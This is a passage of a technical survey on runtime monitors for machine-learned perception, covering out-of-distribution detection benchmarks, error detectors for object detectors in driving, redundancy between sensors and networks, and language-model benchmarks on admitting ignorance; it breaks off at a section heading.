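Generative models can be used to look for unfamiliar pictures because they estimate how probable a picture is. Several groups, including Nalisnick and colleagues in 2019, found that these models can assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple example to show that a good model can be a poor detector. Familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar inputs come from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An exact model of the familiar numbers assigns a low probability to −2.5, although an unfamiliar number would almost never be that low. A badly wrong model centred far below zero assigns higher probabilities to lower numbers, which is the best possible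 ordering for telling the two groups apart. The AUROC is about 0.86 for the exact model and 0.92 for the wrong one.

### Why unfamiliar pictures get through

Training only rewards a classifier for learning features that help separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The features it computed for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

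Larger networks learn more features, and detection improves slowly as they grow. To find the best score that any detector based on a network's features could reach, the same group trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. A designer could not do this for unknown objects. On a hard test built around ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this classifier was still more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC, even with the largest model's features. Real detectors did worse, largely because they gave weight to irrelevant features. Choosing the most useful features for detecting a particular unfamiliar collection raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by over ten points on average, but made the detector worse at detecting other collections.

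Scores based on logits were also poor at separating familiar photographs of several objects from unfamiliar photographs, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A photograph with several objects may have more than one correct label, which lowers the classifier's confidence in each. Pictures of striped textures, by contrast, received about the same confidence as ordinary photographs, although no class fitted them.

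This objection is weaker if the purpose is to detect errors. A classifier may well be more likely to err on an ambiguous photograph, so low confidence can be useful even when the photograph is familiar. Confident answers about striped textures are a problem whether the purpose is to detect errors or unfamiliar inputs.

The usual remedies have drawbacks or work only in narrow cases. As the amount of familiar training data grows, the plausible versions of a network increasingly agree, so their disagreement becomes a weaker sign that an input is unfamiliar. In one experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew. Training a network to be unsure about a collection of outliers improved detection on most tests of new classes, but not on handwritten digits. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of familiar things. Adding an "anything else" class worked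 only for objects similar to the examples used to train that class. A network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", correctly put bottles and cans in that class but failed to do so with hamsters and mice.

### Where the benchmarks stand

The main benchmark for unfamiliar pictures is OpenOOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested nearly 40 methods on ImageNet and found none that was best across all data sets. It divides the data sets of unfamiliar pictures into "near" and "far". For a classifier of small pictures of animals and vehicles, near means other objects, and far means digits, textures and scenery. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied to divide by content this way, so the group sorted the unfamiliar data sets for ImageNet by how hard they were to detect. It also separated the unfamiliar classes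 that methods could train on from those in the test, because an overlap in the previous version had made the task trivial for some methods.

OpenOOD was still in use in 2026. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) takes many of its comparison figures from the OpenOOD leaderboard, and *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, 2026) uses OpenOOD to compare four ways of training a classifier. OpenMIBOOD is its medical counterpart. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) retunes methods for each benchmark because most of the methods' developers had worked with everyday photographs.

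Detectors now do well on easy collections and badly on hard ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built from mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier relabelling project had left 2,597 of the 50,000 validation photographs without a class. Annotators confirmed that 655 of these showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a small freshwater fish labelled in ImageNet as an electric ray. For one strong classifier, the table gives the best result among 21 detectors on each collection.

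| Unfamiliar pictures | Share accepted when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% |
| NINCO, a hand-checked collection | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because they use the best detector for each collection, and a designer can't make that choice after seeing the results. However, the new test uses photographs that people had already mistaken for a familiar class, so they are harder than a random sample of unfamiliar objects.

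Models that compare pictures with written labels did somewhat better. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave them extra labels for things outside the 1,000 classes and scored each picture by how much of its total similarity to all the labels came from the familiar ones. The best model still accepted 51% of the unfamiliar photographs as familiar when the extra labels were about 19,600 close relatives of the familiar classes, generated by a language model. It accepted only 6% when it had the correct labels for those photographs. The model's features could distinguish the unfamiliar objects from the familiar ones, but only if someone had named the unfamiliar ones in advance.

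### Familiar errors

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss errors on familiar ones. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 pictures, of which 500 are unfamiliar, and gets 2% of the familiar pictures and 40% of the unfamiliar ones wrong. A perfect detector flags exactly the 500 unfamiliar pictures:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar picture | 9,310 correct answers pass | 190 errors pass silently |
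| Unfamiliar picture | 300 correct answers raise an alarm | 200 errors raise an alarm |

The detector catches 200 of the 390 errors, about half, and 60% of its alarms are for correct answers. Better recognition of unfamiliar pictures would not change either figure.

Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect detector in 54 experiments, using the known origin of each picture. They added pictures of new objects, pictures with altered brightness or sharpness, and pictures deliberately changed to mislead the network. New objects are the most favourable case for the detector, because any answer about an object outside the known classes is wrong, so every alarm is justified. Even with new objects, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most experiments, and it missed more with the other two kinds of picture.

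The 7% depends on how many new objects the experimenters add. If a network gets 5% of 10,000 familiar pictures wrong and the test adds 10,000 new objects, the perfect detector misses 500 of 10,500 errors, or 4.8%. With only 100 new objects, it misses 500 of 600, or 83%. A road where nearly everything is familiar would be much closer to the second mix, so a half-and-half test can make a detector of unfamiliar inputs look far more useful for catching errors than it would be on that road.

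Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors and found that they ranked differently at catching unfamiliar pictures than at catching errors. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which flags features beyond the range seen in training, caught the largest share of errors but was not the best at catching unfamiliar pictures. When they fitted that range only to training pictures that the network had classified correctly, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were justified stayed about the same. One of their networks had misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, so it made errors even on familiar pictures.

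A monitor can target errors on familiar inputs by checking the network's internal features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding an estimate if the features the network normally relies on are absent. This could catch a confident but wrong estimate from an ordinary-looking picture, provided those features are missing when the error occurs.

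### Plain confidence against specialised methods

Jaeger and colleagues compared how well methods from several research fields find a classifier's errors, which is the task that matters for a safety rule. They used six image collections, including wildlife photographs and microscope images of tissue. The test pictures included ordinary pictures, new varieties of known classes, 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and entirely new classes. Earlier tests of confidence scores had mostly used ordinary pictures. A 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, which included corrupted pictures, was one of a few exceptions.

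None of the specialised methods beat softmax confidence across this range. The table compares softmax confidence with the Mahalanobis distance for a large pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images. The figures are average selective risks, so lower is better.

| Test pictures | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
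| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from a similar collection | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |

The Mahalanobis distance helped detect some new classes but did worse on inputs that the network could still have classified correctly. A car's perception network will encounter both objects that its designers left out and known objects in fog.

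Softmax confidence isn't always best. ConfidNet, which trains an extra component to estimate the probability of the correct class, cut the average risk on ordinary tissue images from 1.0% to 0.5%. But on wildlife photographs, its average risk was 14.3%, compared with 6.2% for plain softmax. The experiments also predate the newest networks and detectors. The 2026 results on Fi-ImageNet-1k don't update these findings, because they concern unfamiliar pictures, not errors.

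Small technical choices can matter as much as the method. Computers usually store these scores as 32-bit numbers, which round any confidence above about 0.99999997 to exactly 1. On another dataset, CIFAR-10, this rounding gave 82% of the vision transformer's outputs the same maximum score. With 64-bit numbers, the AUROC for separating errors from correct answers rose from 0.859 to 0.949. A manufacturer could therefore make a monitor much less useful through rounding alone, even if the network's answers stay the same.

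### Unfamiliarity as one layer of a safety argument

Safety engineers have a different reason to flag unfamiliar inputs. A safety case relies on tests run within the intended operating conditions, and those tests are not good evidence of how the system will behave outside them. Hodge and colleagues point out that a system may well operate safely on an unfamiliar input, but its makers can't guarantee this. On this view, the 300 alarms about correct answers in the four-case table still have some use, because each marks an answer that the maker had no good grounds to trust, even though it happened to be right.

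The same detectors are useful before and after a drive. Developers can use them to find gaps in the training data, and operators to notice slow changes that call for retraining, such as plants growing around an agricultural robot. Hodge and colleagues want developers to set measurable targets for the detectors, including a false alarm rate at a stated detection rate. They also criticise researchers who equate familiar inputs with safe ones, and recommend several kinds of monitoring.

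*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated convoy in which a network reads speed limit signs and a separate check compares each picture's colour values with those of the training pictures. The check flags a picture if a statistical test gives a p-value of 0.01 or less in the red, green or blue channel. A risk model combines the flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the next vehicle and the quality of its sensors. If perception is unreliable according to the model, the vehicle switches to a simpler form of cruise control. The check doesn't use the sign's correct meaning, so it would not flag a familiar sign that the network misreads.

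*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three such monitoring layers on software that finds a runway in a picture taken during landing. One checked the aircraft's position and angle against the operational design domain (ODD). Another compared the picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training pictures. The third checked whether the network's internal features fell within the range they had for correct detections. The software made an error in 20.2% of the 2,212 computer-generated test pictures.

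| Monitor | Wrong pictures rejected | Correct pictures rejected | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD check | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Picture statistics | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together rejected nearly half of the misclassified pictures, but they also rejected 39% of the correctly classified ones, so the error rate among accepted pictures hardly fell. The check of picture statistics rejected misclassified and correctly classified pictures at nearly the same rate, so on this test it was little better at finding errors than rejecting pictures at random. The percentages follow from the shares of all pictures that Dario and colleagues report.

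It did catch every error in pictures with added noise, but at the mildest noise level it did so by rejecting 99.8% of all pictures. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable if such corruption is rare, and it may be acceptable for a landing aid with a good backup. They deliberately chose simple monitors, and better ones could separate errors from correct classifications more sharply. They still conclude that the loss of availability is too high for safety-critical use.

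### Uneven protection

Withholding uncertain answers can widen the gap in error rates between groups of inputs. In the runway experiment, the check of internal features lowered the error rate among accepted pictures from 20.2% to 18.1% when the pictures were clean, but raised it from 60% to 69% when they had medium noise. The rate rose because the check rejected 37% of the noisy pictures the classifier got right but only 6% of those it got wrong. The gap between clean and noisy pictures grew from 40 percentage points to 51.

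The same can happen to groups of people. Suppose a classifier makes 360 errors on 9,000 pedestrians in light clothing and 200 errors on 1,000 in dark clothing. A monitor rejects 900 pictures of the light-clothed group, with 324 errors among them, and 300 of the dark-clothed group, with only 30 errors. The overall error rate among accepted pictures falls from 5.6% to 2.3%. For pedestrians in light clothing it falls from 4% to 0.4%, but for those in dark clothing it rises from 20% to 24%. The monitor has caught 63% of all errors, so it would pass a rule requiring at least 60% detection. A minimum detection rate for each named group would expose the problem.

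### From benchmark pictures to the road

Benchmarks do not measure how often unfamiliar things turn up in use, and the rarer they are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If one picture in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a set of 10,000 pictures would contain ten unfamiliar ones. The best detector on NINCO would catch about eight of them and raise about 500 false alarms. The number of alarms on a real route could be higher or lower, because experimenters set the threshold on ordinary test photographs, and a change of season or camera could shift the scores.

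Most tests also examine new objects and changed conditions separately, although a car's camera can capture both on the same drive, and sometimes in the same picture. The system should flag a new object, but ideally it should label a familiar object in snow correctly and raise no alarm. Zhang and colleagues included altered pictures of familiar objects in what they call full-spectrum tests, which were a significant challenge for all current methods.

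Benchmark scores make the labels look more certain than they are. Of the 2,597 ImageNet photographs without a class, 962 actually showed a familiar class. The annotators could not decide about another 980, even with image searches and suggestions from an AI model. Benchmarks can leave such pictures out, but a car has to respond to whatever is in front of it.

Finally, a benchmark usually gives every error the same weight, regardless of the harm it would cause, and counts every correct alarm as a success, even if it would come too late on the road. To test whether a monitor gives enough warning, an experimenter would have to record when each alarm came and whether the vehicle could still stop.

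## Experiments with object detectors: missed objects and separate monitors

An image classifier labels every picture, so there is always a confidence score to check. A car's camera software must also find the objects, so it uses an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence score. If the detector classifies a pedestrian as a post, a monitor can still check the score on the box. But if it misses the pedestrian altogether, there is no box or score to check, and the output is the same as for an empty road.

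Some misses leave a trace inside the software. Detectors typically propose many boxes and discard those that score below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the detector discards a pedestrian's box that scores 0.4, but a threshold below 0.4 would keep it. The detector proposes no box at all for other pedestrians.

Researchers also count some partial detections as misses. They compare the detector's box with one that a human annotator drew, and divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the result is below 0.5, they usually count the object as missed. A box around only the upper third of a pedestrian fails this test, although a car would probably still brake.

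### Judging the whole picture

A detector draws no box around an object it misses, so many monitors assess the whole picture rather than individual boxes. To train such a monitor, researchers run an already trained detector on labelled pictures, record which pictures contain a missed object, and train a second network to predict whether the detector has missed an object in a given picture.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes such a monitor for the detector YOLOv8. It compares the detector's internal features with those that DINO, a general-purpose vision model, computes for the same picture. Small networks turn each set of features into a vector of 64 numbers. Training pushes the vectors to point in similar directions when the detector finds everybody, and in different directions when it misses someone. The monitor rejects a picture if the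 angle between the two vectors is too large.

The main test used 2,693 everyday photographs of people. On its own, the detector found 64.3% of the people. The group then set the monitor to reject about 5% of the pictures in which nobody was missed. In the pictures the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people.

Zimmermann and colleagues don't report how many pictures the monitor rejected, but their figures give a minimum for the share of people in them. The detector found 0.845 of the people in the accepted pictures and 0.643 of the people in all the pictures. If the accepted pictures contain a share *a* of all the people, 0.845*a* can't exceed 0.643, so *a* is at most 0.76. The rejected pictures therefore contained at least 24% of the people, including at least 67% of those the detector missed. This is a good catch rate, but a car that stopped for every rejected picture would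 stop very often in a busy street.

The monitor helped much less in rain, snow and fog, raising the figure only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The same calculation then guarantees only that it catches at least 22% of the missed people. Across six unusual kinds of picture, including bad weather, cartoons and sketches, the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for new kinds of picture too, but its results contradict this. Three out-of-distribution scores did even worse on the ordinary photographs, reaching at most 65.5%.

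Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, tested a monitor that uses only features from several layers of the detector itself. They tested it on driving images from two datasets, KITTI and BDD100K, and counted an image as an error if the detector missed any vehicle or person in it. The share of correct alarms in the table is derived from the scores they report.

| Detector and pictures | Pictures with a miss that the monitor flagged | Alarms that were correct | AUROC |
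|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 79% | 98% | 0.912 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 80% | 62% | 0.842 |
| DETR, BDD100K | 87% | 89% | 0.805 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 97% | 69% | 0.716 |

In the last row, the monitor flagged 96.9% of the pictures with a miss, but it must also have flagged at least 26% of the pictures without one. The AUROC is the area under a curve that never falls, so the curve stays at or above 0.969 to the right of this threshold's point. The area is therefore at least 0.969 × (1 − false alarm rate). Since the area is 0.716, the false alarm rate must be at least 0.26.

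In that test, the detector's plain confidence scores already reached an AUROC of 0.701, so the internal features added little. They helped more on KITTI, where they raised the same detector's AUROC from 0.735 to 0.842.

An alarm about a whole image doesn't show where the missed object is. The car can slow down or hand over control, but it can't steer around a pedestrian it hasn't located.

### Predicting misses from driving conditions

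A simpler kind of monitor ignores the detector's features and checks whether the detector tends to fail in the current conditions. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained one for the detector YOLOv5 using BDD100K pictures. Its inputs were the weather, the type of road, the time of day, and measures such as brightness, contrast and blur. The method sorted the pictures into ten overlapping groups and gave each group a typical example and a learned rule. In two groups, including one of dark city streets on clear nights, the rule predicted misses. An engineer can read such rules and exclude those conditions from the operational design domain (ODD).

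The group excluded them and tested the monitor on the rest. More than 40% of the remaining pictures still contained a missed object, and the monitor caught about 4% of these. It reduced availability only slightly, raising needless alarms in 1.4% of all pictures. The alternatives were no better at distinguishing pictures with misses from those without. A decision tree caught 47% of the pictures with misses but raised needless alarms in 21% of all pictures, while random flagging caught 51% and raised needless alarms in 24%.

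Salvi and colleagues also counted hazardous misses separately, meaning missed cars in the region directly ahead. Their monitor caught none of them. A neural network caught about 85% but raised needless alarms in 77% of the pictures. Flagging 77% of the pictures at random would catch 77% of the hazardous misses on average. The test contained only about a dozen hazardous misses, so the difference between 85% and 77% is no real evidence that the network could recognise them.

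Salvi and colleagues attribute their monitor's small safety gain to the restricted ODD, which left it little to improve. This explanation is reasonable for hazardous misses, which occurred in about 0.5% of the pictures, but not for misses in general. A more likely reason is that weather and brightness describe the whole picture, while a miss often depends on one small part of it, such as a person half hidden behind a van.

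Kees and colleagues use picture quality in a different way. Instead of stopping the car when the picture is poor, their system lowers the detector's confidence threshold, so that it keeps more of the doubtful boxes. A small model compares 12 properties of the picture, such as sharpness and noise, with those of the training pictures and calculates a familiarity score L. The threshold is then

½ tanh(0.15 (L − 33)) + ½, up to a maximum of 0.7.

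The threshold is 0.5 at L = 33 but only about 0.05 at L = 23, which is so low that the detector reports almost anything that might be a pedestrian.

On BDD100K pictures, the average share of pedestrians that a YOLO detector found rose from 42.8% with a fixed threshold of 0.7 to 47.4%, recovering about 8% of the misses. The average share of its boxes that were correct fell from 99.6% to 98.4%. A threshold of 0.7 is strict for a detector whose boxes are nearly always right, and a lower fixed threshold might have recovered as many pedestrians without any measure of picture quality. Neither approach can recover a pedestrian for whom the detector never proposed a box.

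### Checking over time

A car's camera captures most pedestrians in many consecutive images, so one miss usually does no harm. Tracking software records each object and predicts where it should appear next. In the scenario that Salvi and colleagues use for their safety argument, the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and a crash follows after five more. A tracker can also reveal a miss, because an object that was there a moment ago should not vanish from an open road. But the detector must find an object at least once before the tracker can follow it. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) notes that a tracker cannot "fix" misses, though it can account for them while following an object.

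How much repeated looks help depends on whether the misses are independent. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) analyzes an aircraft system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs while they taxi and has 12 pictures in which to confirm a sign. Pai derives an allowed failure probability of 2 in 10,000 for the learned component from a safety target for the whole system.

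Suppose the system must detect the sign in at least six of the 12 pictures, and the detector misses it in 10% of pictures. If the misses are independent, the chance of fewer than six detections is about 1 in 20,000, well within the target. But whatever hides the sign in one picture, such as a raindrop on the lens, will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case where the detector misses the sign in all 12 pictures or in none, the chance of failure is 1 in 10.

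### The case for an independent checker

Many engineers prefer to have a separate component catch failures. In a doer/checker design, a complex component (the doer) proposes an action, and a second one (the checker) can veto it. The checker should be simple enough to verify thoroughly. If the doer plans a path for a car, the checker might calculate whether the car could still stop before the nearest obstacle.

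In the keynote talk *Edge Cases and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that a doer/checker design might make planning safe, but that validating machine-learned perception would be "more problematic". A checker for planning relies on the detector's list of obstacles, so if the detector misses a pedestrian, the checker will approve a path straight through them.

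Koopman gave two reasons why perception is hard to validate. There may be a great many kinds of unusual object, each so rare that developers are unlikely to encounter it in testing. Detectors are also brittle, so a slight change to an image can make one miss an object it had detected before. Koopman described a tool called Hologram that exposes these weaknesses by adding modest amounts of noise. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, by Koopman and Wagner, lists run-time monitors built from traditional high-integrity software as one possible strategy.

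Such a monitor needs its own perception to catch missed objects, so it is hard to keep simple. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) acknowledges that a monitor simpler than the main system can detect only some of its errors, and that checking for missed objects requires a redundant sensor. A monitor as capable as the detector would probably need another neural network, with the same verification problems.

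One solution is to give the checker an easier task. It only has to detect that something solid is in the way, not recognise it as a pedestrian, and a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) can often do this without a neural network. *Perception simplex* proposes a fault-tolerant design for obstacle detection and collision avoidance, because engineers can't verify neural networks. However, a checker that can't recognise objects may also stop the car for a drifting plastic bag.

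In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues leave perception to the main system but require it to support its conclusions with sensor evidence it can't forge. The monitor only checks this evidence. To show that a lane is empty, the main system could present laser measurements of the road surface all the way ahead. If it had missed a pedestrian, it would have difficulty producing such measurements from where the pedestrian is standing. The method still relies on the sensor, so it could fail if the laser pulses pass through a gap or reflect badly.

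### How often two systems miss the same pedestrian

A checker helps most when it fails at different times from the detector. Suppose each misses 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or 1 in 10,000. If the checker misses half of the pedestrians that the detector misses, both miss 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200. That is 50 times the rate for independent misses, and half the rate for the detector alone.

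Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, express this with the correlation ρ between the failures of two systems. For systems with the same failure probability p, ρ is 0 if their failures are independent and 1 if they always fail together:

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.00505, or about 1 in 200.

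The group measured ρ for pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or everyday objects. When both networks learned from the same pictures, ρ was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for objects. Training them on separate pictures reduced ρ to about 0.58 for letters and about 0.65 for objects, but also made the networks less accurate. Using a different network design or different random starting values barely changed ρ.

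The errors overlapped most where the networks were most confident. For the letters the two networks were least sure about, ρ was as low as 0.25, but for the most confident answers it was close to 1. The exact figures are uncertain, because there were few confident errors and some may be mislabelled pictures. Still, they suggest that a second network is least useful against confident errors, which a confidence score can't catch either.

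Classifiers can't miss an object, so a test with detectors is closer to the problem. Nagao and Machida ran seven detectors on 2,000 pictures from a driving simulator in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026). They report how often at least one detector in a pair was right and how often both were. From these figures we can calculate the average fraction of one detector's errors that the other also makes. The last column of the table applies that fraction to two systems that each miss 1% of pedestrians.

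| Pair | Errors shared | Pedestrians that both miss, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent systems, for comparison | 1% | 10 |
| FCOS and SSD, the pair with the least overlap | 36% | 360 |
| YOLOv8 and RT-DETR | 52% | 520 |
| YOLOv8 and YOLOv11 | 77% | 770 |
| YOLOv8 on two cameras 30 cm apart | 80% | 800 |

The last column is only an illustration. The real detectors made errors on nearly 20% of objects, and at that rate even independent detectors would share about 20% of their errors. The figures also combine misses with false detections. Better detectors might share fewer errors, or more if the objects they still miss are hard for any system. But the ranking is plausible. Detectors of different designs complement each other much better than two versions of YOLO, and a second camera next to the first adds very little.

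Sensors that work on different physical principles should do better. Sunlight that blinds a camera doesn't affect a radar's distance measurements. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues for separate subsystems, such as one that could drive safely on radar and lidar alone. The usual approach merges the data from all the sensors into one picture of the world, and mud on the camera lens can make that picture wrong.

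But different sensors can fail together. For example, every sensor on a car may miss a pedestrian behind a parked van. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration faults, in which each sensor appears healthy but the software places its measurements in the wrong position. It also warns that outside disturbances can combine with wear inside a sensor, and that the result can look like ordinary clutter.

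Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by giving networks views of three-dimensional digits from up to five directions. This reduced the correlation more than their other methods did, but not to the level of independent systems. Neither they nor Nagao and Machida measured how often a real camera and radar both miss the same pedestrian.

Even a weak correlation makes it much harder to prove that a car is safe. In the most favourable estimate by Gottschalk and colleagues, showing directly that camera perception is safer than human drivers would take 1.5 trillion labelled pictures. With two independent systems, each of which needs to be only moderately reliable, it would take about 52 million, but a correlation of ρ = 0.01 would raise that to at least 15 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough to rely on the 52 million figure would take about as much data as testing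 the whole system directly. A manufacturer that claims independence in a safety case therefore needs an argument from physics or design as well as test results.

### The cost of false alarms

If the car brakes whenever either the detector or the checker reports an obstacle, it misses fewer pedestrians but brakes for the false alarms of both. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in the car's path once every 100,000 km, and the checker catches half of these misses but stops the car needlessly once every 500 km. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 km a day would cover 200,000 km daily, so the checker would catch one miss and cause 400 needless stops each day.

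The checker is worth having if a needless stop does, on average, less than 1/400 of the harm of hitting a pedestrian. Most such stops would only jolt the passengers or hold up traffic, but one in front of a lorry on a motorway could kill someone. Kees and colleagues argue that missing a pedestrian is worse than a rear-end collision, because the bodywork protects the people in both cars. A motorcyclist behind the car has no such protection. They also point out that, with an extreme preference for caution, their system would always report a pedestrian when the picture is completely corrupted, and the car would never drive.

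A designer can cut false alarms by having the car wait to respond until an alarm has lasted for, say, half a second. At 60 km/h the car travels about 8 metres in that time. If a pedestrian steps out 35 metres ahead, the car then has slightly less than the 27 metres it needs under the EU's formula for emergency braking.

False alarms are less disruptive when the response is milder than a stop. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tested a milder response on simulated cars that follow another vehicle in various weather conditions. Their software learns in advance how far the perception system's estimates tend to be from the truth. While driving, it works out which real situations could have produced the current estimate and acts on the most dangerous one. If the perception system reports a gap of 30 metres but the true gap could be as small as 22,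 the car behaves as if it were 22.

This made 33 of 45 previously unsafe scenarios safe, and journeys in the corrected scenarios took only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to the true situation being outside the range their software had learned to expect.

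## Experiments with language models: admitting ignorance and finding their own mistakes

A language model can write "I don't know", whereas an object detector that overlooks a pedestrian has no way to show the omission in its output. Experimenters test whether a language model writes this at the right moments by asking it questions to which they have the answers.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, describes early experiments of this kind. Their models answered questions and then estimated the probability that each answer was true. The group also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. But these models gave estimates because the experimenters asked for them, and most people who use a chatbot don't ask. A rule such as the US procurement memo's duty to acknowledge uncertainty depends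 on how often a model does so without being asked.

### Wrong answers and declined answers

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that measures whether models admit when they don't know a fact. The company, which tests and ranks AI models, wrote 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python data libraries. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and declining to answer earns nothing. The net score ranges from −100 to 100.

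Kalai and colleagues propose this penalty for a threshold of 50%, so a model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out the correct answers. A rate of 50% therefore means that when the model failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one half the time, not that half of its answers were wrong.

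The table converts the published percentages into counts per 1,000 questions. Those percentages are whole numbers, so the counts could be off by about ten. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon are Google models, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 are Anthropic models. The last column is the selective risk, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all right and wrong answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score | Selective risk |
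|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 499 | 4% | 46 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 | 11% | 54 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 653 | 173 | 174 | 50% | 48 | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 680 | 220 | 100 | 69% | 46 | 24% |

Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it gave 68 − 46 = 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. The same two relations give the accuracy of Opus 5.5.

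Argon and Fable have the same net score, but Fable gives 200 more correct answers and about ten times as many wrong ones. Which is better depends on the harm from an error. If a wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, the same answers would earn Argon 417 points and Fable 20. If it lost 9, Argon would still have 291, while Fable would be at −1,300. With no penalty at all, Fable would win by 680 to 480. (A model told about a heavier penalty might decline more often, so these figures only mark the same answers differently.)

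A student cramming for a quiz could reasonably prefer Fable, while an agency that answers letters about benefits might prefer Argon if someone handles the 499 questions Argon leaves unanswered.

### How many of its errors a model catches

Argon must have declined mostly questions that it would have got wrong. When it did answer, it was right in 480 of 501 cases, or 96%. Declining at random would also have lowered its rate of wrong answers, but it wouldn't have changed the share of its answers that were right. To reach 96% that way, Argon would have to be able to answer 96% of all the questions correctly, and the highest accuracy on the same list is 68%.

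How well the model separates the two kinds of question depends on how it would have done if it had answered every question. The benchmark doesn't measure this, but a few assumptions cover the plausible range. The calculation counts partial answers as declined.

| Correct answers if Argon had answered all 1,000 | Errors it would have made | Errors avoided by declining | Correct answers lost by declining |
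|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 520 | 499 (96%) | 0 |
| 580 | 420 | 399 (95%) | 100 (17%) |
| 680 | 320 | 299 (93%) | 200 (29%) |

As a monitor of its own errors, Argon catches 93% to 96% of them, with a false alarm rate between zero and 29%. The false alarm rate is probably above zero. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports an accuracy of 50% for Argon on the older set of questions, five percentage points below Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an earlier Google model that is much weaker overall. If Argon knows at least as much as the earlier model, it must have declined or missed some questions it could have answered.

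By the same calculation, Fable 5.1 avoided at most 31% of its potential errors by declining to answer (100 of 320), assuming it would have got all 100 declined questions wrong. If it would have answered half of them correctly, it avoided 19% (50 of 270).

These are two of the strongest models of autumn 2026, and one catches at least three times as large a share of its factual errors as the other. Fable's result only counts refusals, so it doesn't show whether the model lacks a usable signal of doubt or computes one and answers anyway.

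### What moves the rate

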